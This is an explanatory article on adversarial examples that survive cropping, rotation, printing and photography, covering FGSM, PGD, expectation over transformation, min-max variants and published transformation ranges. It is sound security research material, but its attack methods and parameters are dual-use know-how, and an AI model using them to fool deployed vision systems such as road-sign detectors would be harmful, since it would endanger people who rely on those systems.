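# Adversarial examples that survive transformations, in images and audio

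## Why ordinary adversarial examples stop working when the input is changed

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while a person still perceives the original content. In the best-known case, an image classifier labels an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, although the photograph looks unchanged to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term, and researchers have since studied adversarial examples for speech recognisers, malware detectors and other systems.

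Most adversarial examples work only if the model receives the altered file exactly as the attacker left it. If someone crops an adversarial image, rotates it slightly, or prints and photographs it, the model often gives the right answer again. Adversarial audio behaves similarly when someone resamples it or plays it in a room. A change made to an input before it reaches the model is called a transformation. Cameras and microphones always transform what they record, so an attack on a system that takes its input from the physical world has to survive those transformations.

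### How a gradient attack works

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of them. An image classifier takes this list and returns a probability for each class in a fixed set. Its label for the picture is the class with the highest probability. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of the experiments below, has 1,000 classes.

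A neural network computes these probabilities using a large number of internal parameters, which training adjusts to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters (how fast the loss would change with a small change in each of them) and moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gives one number for every pixel value, and the sign of that number shows which way to move the value to raise the loss.

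The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original, and the perturbation budget is the largest perturbation allowed, measured by a stated distance. The two most common distances are the max-norm and the Euclidean norm. The max-norm is the largest change to any single value, so a max-norm budget of 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 lets every value change by up to 16. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it can stay small even when very many values change a little. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also use the number of altered pixels as a distance, and they warn that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly.

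Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct class, $L$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the max-norm budget. The attack changes every input value by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient for that value. The classifier labelled the panda a gibbon after a change no larger than the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store.

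A linear model is the easiest place to see why a small perturbation is enough. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, so adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the input $x$ changes the score from $w \cdot x$ to $w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$. If every entry of $\eta$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as the corresponding weight, the second term equals $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values. The change to each value stays fixed at $\epsilon$ while the effect grows with $n$, so with 150,000 values, many invisible changes add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

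Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. In projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard method, the attacker starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\right)$$

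where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from up to 100,000 random points around a single picture. The final losses lay close together, which they took as a sign that other attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better.

An untargeted attack raises the loss of the correct class to produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss of one chosen wrong class. Both kinds, as described so far, are white-box attacks because they need the model's parameters and gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attacker as one who can only observe the model's outputs. Black-box attacks are often still possible because examples made for one network tend to fool others, as Szegedy and colleagues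 observed.

### Why a small shift undoes the effect

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations of handwritten digits with random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The perturbations are therefore effective because of their pattern, in which each entry has the right sign for its pixel.

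Suppose the picture moves one pixel to the left before it reaches the linear model above. Each entry of the perturbation is then multiplied by the weight for a neighbouring pixel. If neighbouring weights were unrelated, about half of the entries would push the wrong way, the sum would nearly cancel, and the perturbation would be no more effective than noise. For weights of equal size, the sum would typically fall from $\epsilon m n$ to around $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, a drop by a factor of nearly 390 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

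In real networks the decline is less abrupt and takes a few pixels. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) tested the effect of misalignment alone by shifting targeted perturbations across 256 images while keeping the images fixed. After a shift of more than eight pixels, the attacks reached their target 10% of the time, which is chance level for the ten classes used. By contrast, *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) found that shifting 1,000 unperturbed photographs by up to ten pixels in each direction barely changed the loss of four ImageNet networks.

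Resizing does further damage because it smooths away fine detail, which a pure shift leaves intact. Each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, and *The Scissors Effect* (2026) points out that this interpolation acts as a low-pass filter. Very little resizing can be enough. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) includes a cat picture altered so that Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, labels it a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restores the correct label. On a picture 299 pixels wide, Inception v3's input size, this enlargement about the centre moves the outermost pixels by about a third of a pixel.

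Blurring defeats adversarial perturbations that depend on fine detail, but an attacker may be able to find others that do not. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that perturbations against an ordinarily trained network contain more fine detail than natural images do, but that removing fine detail from the input does not make a network robust.

### The dispute over crops, photographs and road signs

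In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) made an early systematic test of whether cropping a picture undoes an adversarial perturbation. For ImageNet photographs and three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, they searched for the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct class out of a network's five most probable classes (its top five). They then cropped each altered picture to the object, using boxes that human annotators had drawn. AlexNet had the correct class in its top five for 78.4% of the original pictures, 0.5% of the altered ones, and 78.0% of the altered ones after cropping. The figures were 87.4%, 1.0% and 83.1% for GoogLeNet, and 85.4%, 0.6% and 82.6% for VGG.

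A crop also removes distracting background, which might help by itself. To check this, Luo and colleagues computed new perturbations on the cropped object alone, then slid the crop window slightly so that background made up 12% of the view. AlexNet's accuracy recovered from 1.8% to 76.8%, which also showed that a perturbation made for one crop fails under another. They hypothesized that networks learn to tolerate moved and rescaled objects because the training photographs contain objects at every position and size, and that this tolerance does not extend to perturbations, which look nothing like objects.

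The size of the recovery is partly due to the experiment's design, which used the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Such a perturbation moves the picture barely past the network's decision boundary, so any weakening restores the correct classification. When Luo and colleagues gave all pictures perturbations of the same, barely visible size, cropping raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. Fooling the networks after the crop took perturbations about five to eight times as large, so cropping made the attack harder but not impossible.

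Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported a more worrying result in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They attacked Inception v3 with the one-step "fast" method, a "basic iterative" version that takes many small steps, and a targeted version that aims at the class the network considers least likely. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone under ordinary indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the page. Software used codes in the corners of each sheet to find the pictures, straighten them and crop them to squares of the original size. Each setting used 102 pictures.

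They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial pictures that the network labels correctly after the transformation. A picture counts only if the network labels the clean version correctly and the adversarial version wrongly. The table gives results for randomly chosen pictures, counting only the network's first choice.

| Attack and max-norm budget (of 255) | Correct, altered file | Correct, photo of altered print | Correct, photo of clean print | Destruction rate |
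|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Fast, 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 46.7% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative, 4 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 63.7% | 52.4% |
| Least likely class, 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Least likely class, 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% |

With the fast method at a perturbation budget of 16, about two thirds of the photographed prints still fooled the network. Photography caused some of those errors, since the network also misclassified a fifth of the clean prints, but the error rate was 43 points higher on the altered prints. The least-likely-class attack was the most effective on the digital files but the least effective on the prints, where it raised the error rate by only 11 points at a budget of 16 and one point at 4. Kurakin and colleagues also selected pictures whose altered files fooled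 the network with at least 80% confidence, and found that the iterative attacks survived photography less often on these than on random pictures. Their explanation is that iterative methods reach high confidence by subtly adjusting pixels relative to one another, and the camera destroys these adjustments.

They then used a computer to make simpler changes to 1,000 pictures. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the examples made with the fast and basic iterative methods, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones. In a black-box demonstration, they also fooled a phone app that used a different classifier by holding prints in front of it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which repeated the print-and-photograph set-up, identifies printer distortion as the major obstacle.

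Photographs taken nearly head-on and then straightened by software do not resemble the view from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) designed their experiments around that objection in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. Their main target was YOLO, a detector, which has to find objects in a scene as well as name them. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs with three attacks. For the fast method, they used a max-norm budget of 51, far above Kurakin's 16, to favour the attacker. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

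At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by the iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. The destruction rate rose from 32% to 86%. This comparison is limited because YOLO also missed most of the clean signs at the longer distance, leaving few detections for the attack to prevent.

Lu and colleagues also made perturbations for 30 signs against a separate traffic-sign classifier, and those made with the fast method worked better from further away. The detection rate was 47% at half a metre and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% for clean signs. These perturbations were coarser, and Lu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation works best at a particular distance and less well at others. A car approaching a sign passes through many distances, so a simple majority vote over the video frames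 should find the sign.

For a road test, Lu and colleagues fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it identified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the others. The evidence on viewing angle is weaker. One altered sign was misread as a toilet from one angle at about 20 centimetres, and Lu and colleagues call this a simple experiment that needs a fuller follow-up. They also concede that their attack on YOLO was not ideal, because much of it targeted outputs unrelated to recognising a stop sign. By December of that year, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, had a method that did fool YOLO and a second detector, including with physical objects, but it required large perturbations.

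The three groups' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Kurakin and colleagues kept the view nearly constant and corrected the remaining variation in software, while Luo and colleagues changed the crop and Lu and colleagues changed the distance. None of them had optimised a perturbation to work across many views. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately did not model the camera, and described their success rates as a lower bound on what an attack that modelled it could achieve. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard objective as maximising the log-probability of the target class for one input, within a limit on the perturbation's size. This objective does not reward a perturbation for still working after a shift or a zoom. Athalye and colleagues replaced it with an average over many transformations, and used that to make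 a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle.

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues asked, "can one construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions?" If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact. Their evidence was consistent with two explanations. Any perturbation too small to notice might also be too small to survive a change of view, or the examples might have failed only because people had made each one for a single fixed input.

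## Optimising for average success over many transformations

Athalye and colleagues introduced their averaging method, expectation over transformation (EOT), in 2017. The attacker first chooses a transformation distribution, which is a set of transformations with a probability for each. The attacker then searches for one altered input that works well on average over that distribution.

### The objective

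For a chosen target class, EOT looks for the altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x'))\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[d(t(x'),t(x))\right]<\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $T$ is the transformation distribution and $t$ is one transformation drawn from it. If $t$ turns the picture by ten degrees and darkens it slightly, then $t(x')$ is the turned, darkened picture that reaches the model. $P(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x'))$ is the probability the model assigns to the target class for that picture, and $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}$ is the average over transformations, weighted by their probability. The distance between two pictures is $d$, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The ordinary targeted attack is the case where $T$ contains only the transformation that leaves the input unchanged.

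Athalye and colleagues did not enforce the budget directly. They subtracted the distance from the objective as a penalty, which gives what mathematicians call the Lagrangian form:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x'))\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[d(t(x'),t(x))\right]$$

$\lambda$ controls how heavily the objective penalises distance. Raising the target probability from 0.5 to 0.9 in every view adds 0.59 to the first term, so the change improves the objective only if it adds less than $0.59/\lambda$ to the average distance. Using a penalty also avoids the projection step in projected gradient descent. Projecting an input back inside a max-norm budget only requires clipping each pixel value, but there is no such simple rule for an average distance over random views. However, $\lambda$ does not fix the size of the perturbation in advance, so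 the attacker has to measure the result and try another $\lambda$ if the perturbation is too large or the attack too weak.

Wiyatno and colleagues describe EOT as a procedure that can be applied to many optimisation-based attacks, with any adversarial loss in place of the log-probability. For an untargeted attack, for example, the attacker can maximise the average loss of the correct class. The attacker usually can't compute the average exactly, so they estimate it from a new random sample of transformations at each step.

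### Measuring distance after the transformation

The distance term compares the original and altered pictures after both have gone through the same transformation $t$, so it measures the difference that remains in the picture the model receives. If $t$ rotates both pictures by 20 degrees, the rotation itself does not count as part of the perturbation. A crop can remove part of the perturbation and a zoom can enlarge it, so the distance depends on the transformation.

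Where the difference is measured matters most for solid objects. For the 3D-printed turtle, $x$ is a texture, the flat colour pattern that wraps around the object, and $t(x)$ is a picture of the turtle from some angle. Athalye and colleagues wanted to limit the visible difference, so they measured it in the rendered pictures. If they had compared the original and adversarial textures instead, a change to a part that rarely faces the camera would have counted as much as a change to the top of the shell.

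A perturbation can be conspicuous in some views even when its average distance is small. For example, a distance of 0.5 in nine views and 5.5 in a tenth averages to 1, the same as a distance of 1 in all ten. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples have noticeable perturbations, but they require that a person can still clearly identify the original class.

For $d$ they used the Euclidean distance in the LAB colour space, which describes a colour by its lightness and its position on two axes, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Distance in LAB corresponds roughly to how different two colours look to a person. Equal numerical changes to the red, green and blue values that screens and image files normally use can look very unequal. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that the conversion to LAB is also differentiable, so the attacker can still compute gradients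 through it.

### Adversariality

To report how well an example works, Athalye and colleagues use a simpler quantity than the objective. Let $C(t(x'),y_{\text{target}})$ be 1 if the model labels the transformed picture as the target class and 0 otherwise. The adversariality of $x'$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[C(t(x'),y_{\text{target}})\right]$$

which is the probability that the attack reaches its target under a randomly drawn transformation. A wrong label other than the target does not count. An attacker cannot usefully maximise this quantity by gradient steps, because $C$ jumps between 0 and 1 and its gradient is zero everywhere else. The log-probability changes smoothly and takes its place during the optimisation.

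A tester estimates adversariality by drawing transformations and counting successes. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use a bound on the number of draws that applies to any probability estimated in this way. To come within $\psi$ of the true value with a confidence of at least $1-\phi$, it is enough to draw

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi}$$

transformations. For an error below five percentage points with 95% confidence, this gives 738 draws. With 100 draws, the same formula guarantees only an error below about 14 points.

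### A four-pixel example

A linear model that takes four-pixel pictures illustrates how averaging affects a perturbation. Let the score for the target class be $w\cdot x$ with $w=(4,1,-2,1)$. Half the time, the model receives the picture unchanged. The other half, every pixel moves one place to the right and the last pixel moves to the front. The first pixel is then multiplied by the second weight, the second pixel by the third, and so on, so the weights on the original pixels, which the attacker perturbs, become $(1,-2,1,4)$.

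Suppose the attacker may move each pixel up or down by one step. The ordinary attack chooses the direction from the sign of the pixel's weight in $w$. EOT uses the sign of the pixel's average weight over the two cases, and these averages are $(2.5,-0.5,-0.5,2.5)$. The table shows how much each perturbation adds to the score, in units of the step size.

| Perturbation | Gain, unshifted | Gain, shifted | Average gain |
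|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the unshifted picture: (1, 1, −1, 1) | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Fitted to the shifted picture: (1, −1, 1, 1) | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| EOT: (1, −1, −1, 1) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first and last pixels have positive weights in both cases, so the attacker raises them. The two middle pixels have weights of opposite sign in the two cases, so changing either one helps in one case and hurts in the other. EOT therefore cannot reach a gain of 8 in both.

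The perturbation must be larger to make up for this loss. Suppose the label changes once the score has risen by 12. The ordinary perturbation needs 1.5 steps per pixel to fool the model on the unshifted picture, but 6 steps to fool it in both positions. The EOT perturbation needs 2 steps for both. That is a third more than the ordinary perturbation needs for the unshifted picture alone. Enlarging the ordinary perturbation until it works in both positions would make it four times as large.

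The attack becomes harder as the distribution widens. If the picture can shift by zero, one, two or three places with equal probability, each pixel is multiplied by every weight equally often, so its average weight is 1. The best perturbation then raises all four pixels, gains only 4, and needs 3 steps. For any linear model, the largest average gain is the sum of the absolute values of the average weights. This is at most the average gain from fitting a separate perturbation to each transformation, and the two are equal only if no pixel's weight changes sign between transformations.

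Neural networks are not linear, but Athalye and colleagues report the same tendency in them. An example that has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees needs a smaller perturbation than one that has to survive rotation, translation and rescaling together. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues found a similar trade-off in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020). They optimised adversarial patches, small pictures that an attacker places in a scene, against the ImageNet classifier ResNet50. They kept the patch size fixed, varied the range of angles used in the optimisation, and tested each patch at all angles. Patches optimised over a wider range had a higher average success rate but a lower peak, much like the gains of 6 and 6 against 8 and 2.

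### When no robust perturbation exists

Athalye and colleagues name two cases in which EOT fails. The first is when the budget is too small, which defeats any attack. In the example above, an attacker limited to 1.5 steps can fool the model in either position but not in both. The second is when the distribution of transformations is too large. Their example is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, so none of the attacker's changes reach the model.

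A distribution can be too demanding even if it contains very few transformations. A shift by one place turns the weights $w=(1,-1,1,-1)$ into $(-1,1,-1,1)$. These average to zero at every pixel, so the average gradient is also zero. Any perturbation that raises the score of the unshifted picture lowers the score of the shifted one by the same amount, so a larger budget does not help.

These weights would make a poor classifier, because a one-pixel shift would also reverse the score of every unaltered picture. A network that recognises rifles from many angles must respond to features that remain when the angle changes, and an attacker can try to add such features to a picture of a turtle. This is a reason to expect robust adversarial examples against good classifiers, but experiments are needed to show whether a small perturbation is enough to produce them.

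### Why the objective averages logarithms

The EOT objective can also average the probabilities themselves, which is how Fendley and colleagues write it. The two versions differ in how they treat uneven success. Suppose one perturbation gives the target class a probability of 0.9 under one transformation and 0.1 under another, while a second perturbation gives it 0.5 under both. The mean probability is 0.5 for each perturbation, but the mean logarithm is −1.20 for the first and −0.69 for the second, so an attacker who averages logarithms prefers the second. With 1,000 classes, a probability of 0.5 is nearly always the highest, so the second perturbation would usually succeed under both transformations and the first under only one.

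The gradient also gives more weight to transformations under which the attack is still failing. The gradient of $\log P$ is the gradient of $P$ divided by $P$, so a transformation under which the target has a probability of 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one under which it has a probability of 0.9.

This can go too far, because the logarithm has no lower limit. Suppose there are ten equally likely transformations, and one perturbation gives the target class a probability of 0.9 under nine of them and 0.0001 under the tenth. Its mean logarithm is −1.02. A second perturbation that gives the target class 0.4 under all ten scores higher, at −0.92. But if the correct class has the other 0.6 each time, the second perturbation never succeeds, so its adversariality is zero, compared with 90% for the first. A higher objective therefore doesn't guarantee more successes, which have to be counted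 separately.

### Average case and worst case

An attacker could instead maximise success under the least favourable transformation. In the four-pixel example with equal probabilities, both approaches give gains of 6 and 6. If the shift happens only one time in ten, the average weights become $(3.7,0.7,-1.7,1.3)$. Their signs match those of $w$, so maximising the average score gives the ordinary perturbation again, with a gain of 8 without the shift and 2 with it. Averaging gives little weight to the rare case, and using logarithms reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. An attacker who maximises the smaller gain still gets 6 and 6, because that gain doesn't depend on the probabilities.

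Optimising for the worst case has the opposite weakness. Suppose that nine transformations in ten leave the weights unchanged and the tenth reverses the sign of every weight. Any gain under the nine is then an equal loss under the tenth, so an attacker who optimises for the worst case can do no better than leave the picture unchanged. An attacker who optimises for the average accepts failure under the tenth and, with a large enough perturbation budget, succeeds nine times out of ten.

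Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, put both approaches into one formula. They sort the transformations into $K$ categories, such as flips, crops and changes of brightness, and solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i F_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(a_i-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $F_i(\delta)$ is the average attack loss in category $i$, which is low when the attack works. The weights $a_i$ are never negative and add up to 1. The algorithm alternates between a step that improves the perturbation and a step that moves weight towards the categories where it is doing worst. A very large $\gamma$ holds all the weights at $1/K$, and the result is EOT with equal weights. A $\gamma$ near zero puts all the weight on the worst category, which Wang and colleagues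 say makes the optimisation unstable. Since each $F_i$ is itself an average, the method can still overlook one bad angle within the rotation category.

They tested untargeted attacks on four classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each altered photograph had to fool the model in six versions: untransformed, flipped horizontally, flipped vertically, with changed brightness, with changed gamma (a non-linear brightness adjustment), and cropped. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with rotation as a seventh version. Its classifiers were harder to fool because they had been trained with adversarial examples. The table gives success rates in per cent.

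| Test | All versions at once, averaging | All versions at once, worst case | Mean over versions, averaging | Mean over versions, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, model A | 55.9 | 60.0 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, model B | 72.2 | 77.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, model C | 56.5 | 63.6 | 87.3 | 88.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, model D | 61.1 | 67.5 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
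| Bui and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 26.0 | 30.5 | 55.3 | 52.2 |
| Bui and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 56.2 | 59.8 | 76.2 | 75.7 |

In every test, the worst-case method fooled the model in all versions at once more often than averaging did, by about four to seven percentage points. It had almost no drawback in Wang and colleagues' tests. The attack on model A became slightly weaker on the unaltered version, where the model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 12.1%, but stronger on the horizontal flip, where accuracy fell from 21.9% to 18.1%. The drawback was clearer in Bui and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, where success on cropped pictures fell from 72.6% to 64.8% and mean success fell by three points.

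The worst-case method had the higher mean success on all four of Wang and colleagues' models, even though averaging is supposed to maximise the mean. This is possible because the attacker minimises an average loss, and can keep lowering it on versions that already fool the model. Bui and colleagues designed their method to avoid this wasted effort. It shifts weight towards the versions that do not yet fool the model and tries only to keep the others fooling it. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on all seven versions for 31.1% of pictures and had a mean success of 55.3%, matching or beating both of the other methods on each measure.

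They also found that the worst-case method does worse than averaging when one perturbation has to fool the model on a large group of pictures. With groups of four CIFAR-10 pictures, the worst-case method fooled the model on 50.1% of pictures and averaging on 37.5%. With groups of twenty, the figures were 14.7% and 24.3%. A larger group is more likely to contain a picture that the perturbation cannot make the model misclassify, and the worst-case method puts effort into it that could have gone to the others.

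### Robust perturbations and universal perturbations

A perturbation that works on many different images is called universal. An EOT attacker averages over transformations of one image, whereas the maker of a universal perturbation averages over many images, normally without transforming them. Success at one does not imply success at the other. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations are "not inherently robust to transformation."

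Xu and Singh later measured this in simulation. They considered an attacker who cannot touch the picture itself, such as one who puts a transparent sticker on a camera lens. They therefore transformed only the perturbation before adding it to the unchanged picture, so the model received $x+t(\delta)$ rather than the $t(x+\delta)$ an EOT attacker would consider. They drew 738 random transformations for each perturbation and counted a transformed perturbation as still working if it changed Inception v3's label for more than 60% of the test photographs.

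None of the transformed versions of a standard universal perturbation met the 60% threshold after rotations of up to 20 degrees either way, while 35.9% did after shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. A perturbation below the threshold can still fool the classifier on many photographs, so the rotated perturbations were not necessarily harmless.

Optimising the average over both images and transformations recovered most of the lost success. With plain gradient descent, the perturbations still worked after 69.9% of the rotations and 96.1% of the shifts. Xu and Singh's algorithm, which keeps improving the perturbation on each batch of images until its estimated robustness passes a threshold, raised these figures to 93.2% for rotations and 97.1% for shifts.

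## Choosing the transformations for images

The transformation distribution determines what an EOT example has to survive. To choose it, an attacker lists every step between the altered file and the model's input that could vary. Each of these steps becomes a random parameter with a range of values.

### Three paths to the model

The transformations are most predictable when a picture stays a digital file. A website might shrink an uploaded picture, compress it as a JPEG and crop the middle to the size its classifier expects. If the attacker knows every setting, the distribution contains a single transformation and there is nothing to average. Usually the attacker doesn't know some settings, such as the new size, the resizing method, the crop position or the compression strength, and draws those at random. JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of coarse and fine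 patterns and rounds the amount of each. It typically rounds the fine patterns most heavily, which can erase a faint, fine perturbation.

If someone prints the picture and photographs it, the printer shifts the colours and the light in the room makes the sheet brighter or darker. The camera then captures the sheet at some size, angle and position, and adds noise. Athalye and colleagues chose their distribution for flat images to approximate this process. Its transformations rescale, rotate and move the picture, change its brightness and add noise. The rotation is within the plane of the picture, like turning a photograph on a table. A sheet seen from the side looks narrower, and its far edge looks shorter than its near one, so an attacker who expects oblique views has to add perspective distortion.

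For a solid object, the transformation is a rendering program that draws the object from a random direction, with part of the surface hidden in every view. Athalye and colleagues write the picture as $Mx+b$, where $x$ is the texture, $M$ holds the weight of each texture pixel in each pixel of the picture, and $b$ supplies the background. Both $M$ and $b$ change with the pose. For objects they meant to print, they also simulated lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. Nobody can model the physics exactly, so they optimised over this approximation and relied on the result carrying over to real photographs.

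### The published ranges

Athalye and colleagues published the ranges of their transformation parameters for flat images, simulated objects and printed objects. They drew every parameter independently and, except for the Gaussian noise, uniformly within its range. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Parameter | Flat image | Simulated object | Printed object | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
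| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 | – | – | Size of the picture in the camera's view |
| Camera distance | – | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.0 | How far away the viewer stands |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | any | any | Tilt of the sheet or camera; direction from which the camera sees the object |
| Translation | any in-bounds | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 | Position in the frame |
| Background colour | – | 0.1 to 1.0 per channel | 0.1 to 1.0 per channel | Surroundings, as one solid colour |
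| Brightness shift | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 | Light added to or taken from every pixel |
| Brightness factor | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 | Lighting at half to double strength |
| Shift per colour channel | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 | Printer adding too much or too little of a colour |
| Factor per colour channel | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 | Printer making a colour too weak or too strong |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 | Random error in the camera's sensor |

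The ranges for distance are narrow. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so a scale of 0.9 to 1.4 covers camera distances that differ by a factor of up to about 1.6. For the objects, the factor is only 1.2. Lu and colleagues photographed their stop signs from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, a factor of 3, so neither range would have covered their test.

The colour and lighting ranges for printed objects are wide by comparison. A shift of 0.15 is about 38 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, more than twice the largest perturbation budget in Kurakin's experiments. If the factors apply before the shifts, the darkest combination turns a colour value of 0.4 into 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.15 − 0.15 = −0.16, below black. The brightest turns it into 1.34, above white. Such extremes are rare because the parameters are independent.

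The shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits. A brightness factor drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2.0 brightens the picture twice as often as it darkens it, because two thirds of that range lies above 1. An attacker who expects dim and bright rooms equally often can draw the logarithm of the factor uniformly instead.

### Cropping, rotating and resizing as pixel operations

A crop copies a window of the image and discards the rest. If the window starts $i$ rows down and $j$ columns across, the output pixel in row $a$ and column $b$ is $x_{a+i,\,b+j}$. The crop removes any part of the perturbation outside the window and shifts the remainder to a new position in the model's input.

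A rotation usually works backwards from the output. For each output pixel, the software calculates where in the original picture its value should come from. If $(u,v)$ is the pixel's position measured from the centre and $\theta$ is the angle, the source position is

$$(u\cos\theta+v\sin\theta,\ -u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta)$$

With $\theta$ at 22.5 degrees, the pixel at (100, 0) takes its value from (92.4, −38.3). No pixel is exactly there, so the software interpolates between neighbours. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on nearer ones. Here the weights are about 45%, 28%, 16% and 10%.

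Resizing also calculates a source position for each output pixel and interpolates. For example, a perturbation might change eight neighbouring pixels before the software halves the picture's width by averaging each pair.

| Pattern | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | +8, −8, +8, −8, +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Coarse | +8, +8, +8, +8, −8, −8, −8, −8 | +8, +8, −8, −8 |

The fine pattern disappears, while the coarse one keeps its full strength. Much smaller changes also weaken the fine pattern. Sampling it a third of a pixel off centre, which is the shift at the edge of OpenAI's enlarged cat picture, reduces its strength from 8 to about 2.7 (⅔ × 8 − ⅓ × 8).

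The resizing method matters too. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each pair instead of averaging the two, so it would turn the fine pattern into +8, +8, +8, +8 or −8, −8, −8, −8, depending on which pixel it copies. An attacker who does not know the target's method therefore has reason to include several. Optimising over many sizes and methods favours coarse perturbations, because they change least when the size or method changes.

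Athalye and colleagues write all their flat-image transformations as $t(x)=Ax+b$, which makes them easy to differentiate. Each row of $A$ holds the weights for one output pixel. For a crop, a row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For a rotation with bilinear interpolation, a row has up to four nonzero weights that add to 1. Brightness and colour factors multiply the rows, while brightness shifts and noise go into $b$. JPEG compression does not fit this form because it involves rounding.

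### Random colour errors and fitted colour maps

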